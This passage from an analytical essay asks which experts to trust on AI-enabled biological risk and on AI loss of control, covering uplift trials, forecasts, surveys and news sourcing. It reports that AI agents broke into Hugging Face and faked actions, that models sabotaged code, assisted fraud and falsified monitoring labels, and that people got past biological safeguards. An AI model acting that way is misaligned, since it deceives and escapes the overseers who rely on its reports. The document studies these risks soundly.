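Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. The bomber's case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire difficult technical skills, but not how many others tried and failed. Chemistry is also more forgiving than biology because a contaminant in a chemical doesn't multiply. The conversations with the models show that the guidance was sound on paper, a kind of evidence Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers insufficient.

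Part of the dispute is about what "tacit" means. The Belfer Center warns that language models can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge." That is possible if the knowledge is a technique that nobody had bothered to write down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can put some know-how into words when they work together, but says that the rest only comes with practice. Researchers can investigate how much of the work depends on each kind of knowledge by putting beginners in a laboratory.

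### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, did this in the summer of 2025. Its study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with biological safeguards switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus, using a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

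Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the three core tasks (6.6 percent), as did four of the 77 who also had AI models (5.2 percent).

This doesn't prove that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few people succeeded that the study had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Among people with models, 69 percent managed to grow human cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely,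 to 2.62.

The trial supports the biologists' conclusion better than it supports their explanation. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet. The beginners did much worse at assembling DNA, where part of the difficulty was choosing the right materials from written sequences, which models often got wrong. Better models could correct this failure of explicit knowledge without anyone gaining manual skill.

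Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the tacit knowledge argument, since a video can show a technique instead of describing it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

A real attacker would face difficulties that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did separate tasks instead of one continuous project. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks, more practice with AI and better models than those of 2025. The researchers say their result may not be a good estimate of the worst case.

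The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The companies would presumably prefer a finding of no uplift, while a biosecurity funder might find it easier to justify its work if the trial found a danger. Each of these two funders had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither had authority over the trial's design.

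Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues gave beginners many of the same models and got very different results. Both can be right, because they measured different steps. Suppose a beginner must first work out what to do and then do it by hand. If a model raises the chance of success at the first step from 30 to 90 percent, while the chance at the second stays at 5 percent, the overall chance of success triples from 1.5 to 4.5 percent. In a trial with 75 people in each group, this would typically mean one success without the model and three with it, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. A model can therefore produce a large gain on a written test and no detectable gain in the laboratory, even if the gain is real and has made an attack more likely.

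A model might help a trained virologist more than it helps an undergraduate, because she can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The trial provides little evidence about how much a model helps trained virologists.

### What specialists expected of AI

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how AI would change the risk of an epidemic. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The figures below come from the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

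Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated it for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some capability by early 2026.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
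| The same, but AI companies block attempts to get round safeguards and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

Most participants thought that AI would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to test OpenAI's o3 model, and found that AI had already matched such a team as of April 2025. AI probably also had a second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

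This error also affects the 0.3 percent. Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster gives to AI matching the virologists in time, and *r* her estimate of the risk if it doesn't. For her estimates to be consistent,

0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Even if *r* were zero, *p* could be no higher than 0.2. Anyone who gave both median answers must therefore have thought the capability unlikely to arrive in time. The medians can come from different people, so they needn't satisfy the equation exactly. Still, the figure was partly a forecast about machine learning, though it looks like a biologist's judgment of an epidemic.

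Meeting the condition doesn't by itself justify replacing 0.3 percent with 1.5 percent, because people who thought the capability was years away may have imagined that its early arrival would bring other dramatic advances. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey of 77 people about a similar outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3 percent, even though the institute had already published the o3 result. Either these forecasters hadn't heard about the result, or they gave a test score less weight than the first panel had.

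Domain scientists are therefore poor sources on when AI will reach a given level. Superforecasters made the same mistake, so it isn't unique to biologists. A reporter who hears a virologist say that AI "can't do that yet" should ask which model she last used and when. The error doesn't discredit what she says about how a virus behaves, or about which experiments usually fail and why, because none of that depends on when a model passes a test.

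Predicting how beginners will perform is a different task. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they were known.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
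| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, even though the tasks were close to their own work. They may have been thinking of students who had chosen the subject and had a teacher, or they may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. But they expected models to raise success by only a third, while the superforecasters expected models to double it. The virologists' ratio is close to Hong and colleagues' later estimate of 1.3 for the core tasks. With 17 virologists this could be luck, but it suggests asking virologists what a task involves and asking people who have run trials how many beginners will manage it.

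After learning the results, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept theirs and 9 raised theirs. The median fell to 0.2 percent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 percent if a future trial found success rates of 25 percent with models and 5 percent without. Quoting only these medians leaves out how much the forecasters disagreed. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

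These numbers come from a small group of researchers who often work together. Luca Righetti is a senior author of the laboratory trial, co-wrote the 2025 forecasting study and built the risk model described below. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio worked on both the forecasting study and Zhang and colleagues' tests of beginners. By Goldman's standard, agreement among them should count for less than agreement among researchers without such ties. The laboratory result is more persuasive than most in this respect, because most people who had made predictions about it were wrong.

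### Biological design tools

Biosecurity specialists worry about biological design tools as well as chatbots. These tools learn from experimental data to predict or design molecules, and the scientists who build and test them are best placed to judge them. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assessed what such tools could do. It gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and learned from about 200,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment.

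Good data of this kind are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the report. In March 2025 the tools had only a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. The report treats new data as an early sign of new capabilities, so a journalist could ask a protein designer whether anyone has released a dataset that would let a tool do something it couldn't do before.

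The report measures what design tools can do, but not whether a beginner could use one or make what it designs. A committee member wrote for The Connected Ideas Project that the truth about AI and biosecurity was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people claimed.

Many protein designers think their field can govern itself, as their 2024 pledge on responsible AI development implies. They understand the tools better than any regulator and can often see early which work is dangerous. They also produce much of the data the tools need, so they can withhold it. But a pledge binds only the people who sign it, and they have the same interest in keeping regulators out that Gieryn found in other professions.

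Self-government also depends on other safeguards working. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that AI could design dangerous DNA sequences that current screening tools would miss. A protein designer can say whether such a sequence would be likely to work, but people who run screening systems are better placed to say whether a supplier would notice the order.

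### Who can answer each step

Righetti combines the separate judgments in a model of one scenario, in which an individual or very small group tries to start an epidemic. He multiplies estimates of how many people have relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, how many would escape detection, how many would try, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. A sixth estimate covers the deaths. He puts the annual probability of such an epidemic at 0.15 percent. It rises to 1 percent if AI enables another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers write satisfactory plans. His 90 percent range for the second figure is 0.15 to 13 percent. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

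Some of the most influential numbers in the model are unrelated to biology or AI. Righetti assumes that about 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates would try to make such a virus in a given year, and that capable AI would double this. Virologists and model testers have no special knowledge of how many would try. Evidence about attempts is also easy to misread. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got round its biological safeguards. But Anthropic described them as "working scientists" and did not say they meant any harm.

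| Step | Question | Whom to ask | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of chatbots | What does the model know about laboratory work? | ML safety researchers, with virologists to write and mark the questions | Virology Capabilities Test |
| Capability of design tools | Could a tool design something more dangerous than what exists in nature? | Protein designers and computational biologists, with laboratory scientists to test predictions | National Academies report |
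| Uplift in knowledge and planning | Do people with a model find better answers or write better plans? | Social scientists to design the comparison; biologists and security specialists to judge the results | Zhang and colleagues; Mouton and colleagues |
| Uplift in the laboratory | How much further do people get in practice with a model? | Laboratory biologists who have run trials with people at that level of skill | Hong and colleagues |
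| Attempt | Who would try, and how often? | Scholars of terrorism and intelligence analysts | Records of past attacks; AI companies' misuse reports |
| From organism to weapon | Could a group get through the later stages of development? | Historians and social scientists who study weapons programmes; former inspectors | The Soviet cases that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes |
| Defences | Would safeguards, DNA suppliers or the police stop it? | People who test AI safeguards, specialists in DNA screening, and police | Zhang and colleagues on safeguards; forecasts of the effect of screening |
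| Harm | How far would an outbreak spread, and how many would die? | Epidemiologists and public-health officials | Past epidemics; Righetti's model |
| Timing | When will AI reach a given capability? | ML safety researchers and forecasters who have used current models | The missed forecasts of 2025 |

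## Whom to ask about alignment and loss of control

Loss of control has no older discipline or profession devoted to it, because no AI system has yet escaped human control for good. Virologists, by contrast, were studying viruses, and security practitioners were investigating break-ins, long before anyone asked them about AI. Most people who specialise in loss of control chose to do so because they already thought the danger was serious. It is therefore often fair for skeptics to call the specialists self-selected, and for the specialists to call the skeptics uninformed.

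The field also lacks some of the institutions that outsiders use to find experts. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected AI safety papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety, so they gathered many of the papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

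### Four claims to authority

Roman Yampolskiy, who coined the "Wrong Experts" label, regards AI safety as a specialty that most AI researchers have never studied. In *AI Risk Skepticism* he compares them to a cement expert, who may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He reasonably expects anyone who comments on the subject to have read its main books or survey papers, since people can't refute arguments they haven't encountered.

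Yampolskiy's appeal to consensus is weaker. He defines AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk," and the consensus he describes is mainly that of the AI safety community. People who joined a field because they were worried will agree that there is something to worry about, whether or not they are right. By Goldman's reasoning, their agreement on that point adds little evidence. Yampolskiy concedes that evidence about superintelligent systems is weaker than evidence about existing ones, since nobody can test a system that doesn't exist.

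Many machine-learning researchers reply that predicting what a trained system will do is a machine-learning question, so they are the right people to judge it. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was skeptical of large-scale loss of control and of an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, has described the difference in method behind this dispute. Engineers reason from problems they have seen in real systems, while people who take what he calls the philosophy approach reason about the limit of very advanced systems. Engineers are less likely to be misled by an elegant argument, but they can miss problems that appear only in systems more capable than any they have built. The panel's doubts about computers designing computers look weaker now that evaluators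 are measuring how much AI speeds up the development of new models.

Ethics and social-science researchers complain that the field defines safety too narrowly. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American texts. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats safety as the prevention of unintended harm, including discrimination, when people use a system normally. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, mainly aimed to prevent mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could be safe by either standard and unsafe by the other. Wang also quotes Kamala Harris, then vice president, who asked an AI safety summit whether explicit deepfakes made by an abusive partner are not "existential" for the woman they threaten. Wang interprets this as asking "safety for whom?" Lazar and Nelson raise a similar question in the title of their *Science* article,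 *AI safety on whose terms?*

This is a claim about which harms deserve attention, and people who study discrimination or automated welfare systems are well placed to make it. It is not evidence that loss of control is unlikely. A committee planning a hearing on "AI safety" may need an ethics researcher, an alignment researcher or both, depending on which harms it means.

Finally, some skeptics say nobody can be an expert on an event that has never happened. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, objects that doomsday scenarios depend on "a long sequence of if-then contingencies" and that the catastrophe doesn't happen if any one of them fails. The strength of this objection depends on how likely each step is. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 50 percent chance of following from the last, the whole chain has about a 0.1 percent chance. At 90 percent per step, it has a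 35 percent chance. Judging this objection therefore requires someone who can estimate those odds, and if the skeptics are right that nobody has such expertise, nobody can confidently rule out loss of control.

### What machine-learning researchers know about alignment

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey that tested whether AI researchers know the literature they are accused of ignoring. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. About 66 percent of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent, at most ten people, were safety researchers. Most of these safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

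Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well." The table leaves out two terms that nearly everyone knew, machine learning algorithms and logistic regression.

| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise and evaluate AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
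| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Training a model to make its average error on the training data as small as possible | 43% |
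| Markov random fields | A way of representing which variables in a problem depend on one another | 41% |

The 63 percent includes people who had heard of instrumental convergence but knew nothing more about it. Field mistakenly writes in his abstract that only 21 percent "had heard of" the idea. In his results, 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 37 percent knew at least a little.

The last two rows suggest that respondents who don't recognize a term may still know the idea. More than 40 percent of respondents also said they had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in machine-learning theory that many people use without knowing its name. The same may be true of instrumental convergence. Most respondents didn't know the term, but 51 percent agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems.

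Field found that people who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. He suggests that some skepticism comes more from ignorance of the research than from disagreement with it, and Yampolskiy's argument depends on something like this being true.

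But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, and this could produce the same pattern. Suppose a survey reaches 100 people, including ten safety researchers who all know a certain term and don't think the risks are overstated. Of the other 90 people, 20 know the term and 70 don't, but half of each group thinks the risks are overstated, so knowing the term makes no difference among them. Yet across the whole survey, 10 of the 30 people who know the term (33 percent) think the risks are overstated, compared with 35 of the 70 who don't (50 percent), a 17-point gap due entirely to the ten safety researchers.

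Field's data are consistent with this. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 and the academics 3.27. Across the whole sample, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting that statement was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Field doesn't report the correlation without the safety researchers, which would be the obvious check. He acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

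Field's survey also included a small experiment in which he gave each participant one of four short passages at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. If ignorance causes skepticism, the warnings should have changed some minds. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not clearly enough to show that the reading had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, and a five-minute excerpt is a poor substitute for knowing a literature. A better experiment would be to pay randomly chosen machine-learning researchers to spend several weeks reading the best safety papers, and some alignment researchers to spend as long reading the best criticism.

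People who know the alignment literature well can still disagree about it. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced AI for many years, says that safety studies have adopted an anthropomorphism that "approaches dogma." He criticises the assumption that any sufficiently capable system must resemble an animal. He sees no reason to assume that AI systems will behave like single creatures with a will to live, because they don't descend, as animals do, from ancestors that had to struggle to survive and reproduce. An alignment researcher might answer that a system could resist being switched off without an evolved will to live, because being switched off would stop it from finishing almost any task.

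A skeptic's unfamiliarity with the field is a reason to give her opinion less weight, but not to think it wrong. A reporter can test her knowledge by asking her to explain why people believe in instrumental convergence before she criticizes it. The reporter should also ask alignment researchers for the best objection to their own views.

### How the AI safety community formed

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions, according to Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed did some of the research. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student who reads a forum may get career advice there, enter a prize competition whose judges also post on it, and later write papers that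 draw in other students. The forecast, the paper and the prize-winning essay can then look like independent evidence even though their authors learned the subject from the same people.

That makes their agreement weaker evidence but doesn't show that any of them is wrong. Most specialties attract people who think the subject is important and who then learn shared assumptions. Mainstream computer science has its own pressures. Tech Policy Press's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the editors of the journal issue that carried Ahmed's study, who think the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their publications.

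Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to measure how much the ethics and safety communities differ in what they study. They compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers dating up to July 2025, using software to find common words and topics. One of the two researchers then read all the titles and abstracts and sorted them by the risks they addressed.

The ethics papers contained almost all the discussion of companies that collect data without consent, managers who use algorithms to direct workers, and people who cannot appeal an automated decision. Only the safety papers gave much attention to AI systems that improve themselves, collude with each other or give misleading accounts of their own reasoning. Both sets raised concerns about systems nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The safety papers became more like the ethics papers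 over the years, although the researchers warn that some of this change may come from AI tools that make everyone's prose sound alike.

The map supports the ethics researchers' complaint, since the safety papers contain little about several ways AI already hurts people. It also shows that ethics researchers have published little on the problems most closely tied to loss of control, which is a good reason to look elsewhere for an expert on those. But the safety collection also includes many papers on ordinary faults, such as systems that fail when their data change, so having published on "AI safety" doesn't make someone a specialist in alignment.

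Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe four ways the two communities deal with each other: they attack each other, ignore each other, share a stage without engaging, or work through their disagreements on a common problem. Sharing a stage can mislead an organiser, because a panel with one speaker from each side looks balanced even if neither answers the other. The organiser can address this by asking both speakers the same question, such as how they would know whether a model's account of its own reasoning was true.

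The two groups also differ over what counts as good evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Respondents judged how useful research on people and other methods, such as automated benchmarks, would be for studying four risks, including human extinction. Technical researchers favoured research on people less than social scientists did and collaborated less with other disciplines. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence was perhaps "easier to manipulate" than numbers.

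The gap between social scientists and technical researchers is smaller than it sounds. In the study's statistical model, a score of zero means rating the two kinds of method as equally useful. For a severe risk that already exists, social scientists score 0.74 and technical researchers 0.42, so both prefer research on people. For a severe future risk, such as extinction, the technical researchers' score falls to 0.09. They seem to think such research is useful in general but can contribute little on extinction. The study recruited participants mainly through a conference meant to bring the disciplines together, so the divide may be wider elsewhere.

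The technical researchers have a point, since nobody can run an experiment in which humanity loses control of AI. But loss of control also depends on what people do. Someone who studies how tired or hurried people respond to alarms could probably have said something useful about the warning that OpenAI's staff dismissed before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### How often specialists agree

Even if alignment is a real specialty, its members might not agree enough for an outsider to rely on any one of them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some of the only direct evidence. The study tested whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, which required measuring how well people judge them. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed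 their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a colleague shared that preference 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68 percent, only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and also reported strong confidence.

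Baig and colleagues built their final test from pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained. Other researchers' scores matched those preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. People are likely to quote this figure, but it measures how often specialists agree when one of them is sure and sees a big difference, and is weak evidence of how often they agree in general. A stricter comparison, using only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83 percent but covered just 50 of the 92.

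Agreement of 53 percent doesn't mean that the individual judgments were worthless. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *a*. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 53 percent then corresponds to an *a* of about 0.62, and agreement of 77 percent to about 0.87. Judges who are right 62 percent of the time are worth consulting, particularly in groups. But the ten researchers came from two organisations, a fellowship and a research centre. If they share some mistakes, the true values of *a* would be lower.

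Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17 percent of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A careful conversation can settle these disagreements. In another 21 percent people valued importance, novelty and practicality differently. The most common reason, at 23 percent, was that people had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. Disagreements over loss of control are also of this kind, and talking doesn't settle them.

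Choosing between research proposals differs from judging a risk, and all the proposals came from one model, which may have made them unusually hard to tell apart. Still, a funder or reporter who asks one alignment researcher whether a line of work is promising should expect a second to disagree quite often. It helps to ask how confident the researcher is and whether they have discussed the question with someone who disagrees.

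A field whose members often disagree needs good ways to check its results. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie looked for signs of such checking in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main result, though nine discussed their own limitations. Ten papers is a very small sample, and Navaie coded them alone while arguing for new rules, but even the top of his margin of error puts the share of papers citing such checks at 28 percent.

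Navaie proposes eight principles for alignment research. The most useful to outsiders is that any major safety claim should face at least one hostile replication, in which an independent team tries to show that it is wrong. Even before the field adopts this principle, journalists and committee staff can ask whether anyone who expected a claim to be wrong has tried to disprove it.

### What became testable in 2026

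Some claims about loss of control that were speculative a few years ago now describe recorded events, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents also faked some of their actions. That month, Anthropic published case studies of leading models from several developers that had sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. These systems broke rules on the way to completing tasks, which a system can do whether or not it has motives of its own. One of Field's respondents had written that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives," and that may still be true in some philosophical sense.

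The new evidence supports part of what alignment researchers had predicted. The agents at Hugging Face adopted a harmful sub-goal that nobody had given them because it helped with their task, which is the kind of reasoning behind instrumental convergence. They were not trying to preserve themselves or gain lasting power, and OpenAI eventually stopped them. The break-in does not prove that AI will seize control, but the claim that there is no evidence at all is out of date.

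Researchers can also measure many kinds of misbehaviour in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten faults that public benchmarks can detect, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They had AI agents look for training methods to reduce each fault, and gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to do the same. The agents' best methods worked better, and starting the agents with the humans' ideas made no difference.

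Eight hours is a short time for a research project, so the result doesn't show that experience is useless. But where a benchmark exists, anyone can compare two methods by running them, so credentials and reputation matter less. A machine-learning researcher with no background in alignment can earn authority on these questions by getting results. Chen and colleagues contrast such questions with problems like scalable oversight, where no benchmark can separate good answers from bad ones and the result depends on fallible human judgment. On those problems an outsider still has to rely on specialists' reasoning, and *TASTE* suggests that they will often disagree with each other.

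Tests that find nothing are harder to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. That is good news about those models, and it shows that people who worry about sabotage can report not finding it.

The reassurance such a result gives depends on the number of tests. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After 3,000 clean tests the rate could still be 0.1 percent, or 1,000 failures a day for a model that does a million tasks a day. The calculation also holds only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and a deceptive model would not. Navaie makes the same point when he calls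 alignment an evidence-of-absence problem. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, and they have long records of earlier aircraft to work from. Alignment researchers have no comparable record, and the systems they study keep changing.

More of the steps from a trained model to a catastrophe can now be tested by experiment, and people from several fields can check them. The main exception is the step from today's models to much more capable ones. Alignment researchers have thought about that step longer than anyone else, so they are the best source for the arguments, but nobody has shown that they can predict the outcome. The table lists who is best placed to assess each part of a loss-of-control claim.

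| Step | Question | Whom to ask | What to ask them for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | What does the system do when breaking a rule would help it finish a task? | Alignment researchers who have tested that model; the machine-learning researchers who trained it | Transcripts and failure rates, and what the training rewarded |
| Deception | Does it behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching? | Alignment researchers, with behavioural scientists to design the tests | How many tests they ran, and whether an independent team has tried to overturn the result |
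| Capability | Could it get out of its test environment or avoid monitoring? | ML safety researchers who test models, with penetration testers | The conditions of the test, and how much help the model had |
| Defences | Would the company's computer systems contain it? | Infosec practitioners, with researchers who try to fool AI monitors | Results of attempts to defeat the defences |
| Human response | Would staff notice a warning and act on it in time? | Social scientists who study organisations; incident investigators; current and former employees | What happened after earlier warnings |
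| Future systems | Would a much more capable system do the same, or worse? | Nobody reliably; alignment researchers and their best-informed critics for the arguments, forecasters for probabilities | Dated predictions about smaller events, and what would change their minds |
| Harm | How much damage could an uncontrolled system do, and could people recover? | Operators of the systems it could reach, such as power grids and banks; domain scientists for particular weapons | Which systems they could run by hand, and for how long |
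| Priority | How much attention does this deserve compared with harms AI already causes? | Ethics and social-science researchers for evidence about present harms; elected representatives for the decision | Who bears each harm, and who would pay to prevent it |

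## How journalists choose sources

A reporter who knows that a question calls for a penetration tester or an epidemiologist still has to reach one before her deadline. News about AI often breaks in the afternoon and the story is due that evening, so she calls people who are easy to find, answer quickly and speak clearly, though these qualities don't show that they know the answer.

### Where reporters find experts

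Company announcements are the easiest source for reporters to use. They come with quotations and a spokesperson, often under an embargo, which is an agreement to hold a story until a set time. An embargo gives reporters time to prepare, but it lets the company decide when the public hears the news and which outsiders are ready to comment. First-day stories tend to follow the company's version because nobody else has had time to check it. When Anthropic announced a 2025 espionage campaign that had used Claude, it overstated how fast the model had worked and corrected the figure the next day. A reporter who published the story on the first day could easily have repeated the error.

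Reporters also go back to people they or their competitors have quoted before. Editors regard a famous scientist as a safe choice, and one quote leads to more because television producers find guests in recent news stories. This habit favours people who hold strong views and have time for interviews. It also encourages epistemic trespassing, in which experts make judgments outside their field, because reporters end up asking a pioneer of neural networks about viruses and jobs.

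University press officers are good at connecting journalists with domain scientists, because they know which researchers work on what and can often find someone within hours. But their job is to promote their own university's researchers and newest papers, so they rarely recommend a researcher elsewhere who thinks one of those papers is wrong.

The Science Media Centre in London has tried since 2002 to get scientists into the news while a story is still running. It collects comments from researchers, sends them to journalists and holds briefings. Germany, Australia and New Zealand have similar centres, and SciLine does comparable work in the United States. Unlike a search engine, these services look for people who work in the relevant field. They favour academics who can write a clear paragraph at short notice. They also send the same comments to many newsrooms, so one researcher's opinion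 can appear in several newspapers.

Open letters give reporters a long list of names and a text that everyone on the list has endorsed. They are good evidence that people hold a view, but a signature doesn't show what the signer has checked. Social media is faster than any of these routes, but the people who post first and most confidently get the most attention. It can also lead a reporter to engineers whom no press office would suggest.

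### Counting who gets quoted

J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism analysed 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry accounted for 33 percent of the sources, almost twice academia's share.

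Those figures predate ChatGPT and most of the public argument about catastrophic risk. But a 2026 study of 37,954 articles from four countries found economic actors in about 85 percent of them. Research on Canadian coverage found that it relied on a few scientists.

The 33 percent figure is a share of sources and the 85 percent figure is a share of articles, so together they don't show that industry's share rose. Both studies could describe much the same habits. If a third of all sources come from industry and reporters pick each source independently, an article with one source has a 33 percent chance of including someone from industry, and an article with five sources has an 87 percent chance (1 − (2/3)⁵).

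The 2026 study traced differences in source diversity to how often newsrooms ran stories with several sources. The link is partly automatic, because a story with one source can't be diverse. It still suggests that an editor who wants a wider range of voices should first look at how many stories allow reporters time to call a third or fourth source.

These counts don't measure accuracy, because a story that quotes only the company may be right and one with six sources may be wrong if all six are repeating the same rumour. To find out whether industry sources make coverage less accurate, researchers would have to take claims that were later confirmed or refuted and compare stories that relied on different sources. The counts also don't show that industry's share is too high, because they treat all quotations alike. Company staff are often the best source on what an unreleased model can do but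 a poor source on whether governments should regulate it.

### False balance

False balance means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or informed opinion strongly favors one. The standard example is news coverage of climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles published in leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. They found that 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming, which climate scientists overwhelmingly held, and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it.

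Coverage of AI risk is harder to balance because informed opinion is lopsided on some steps in a risk claim and divided on others, so a reporter has to decide about balance separately for each step. In surveys, researchers disagree widely about the chance of an existential catastrophe, and a story that left out the skeptics would give a false impression of consensus. But it is now known that AI agents can break into a well-protected simulated network, and a skeptic who denies this doesn't deserve half the article.

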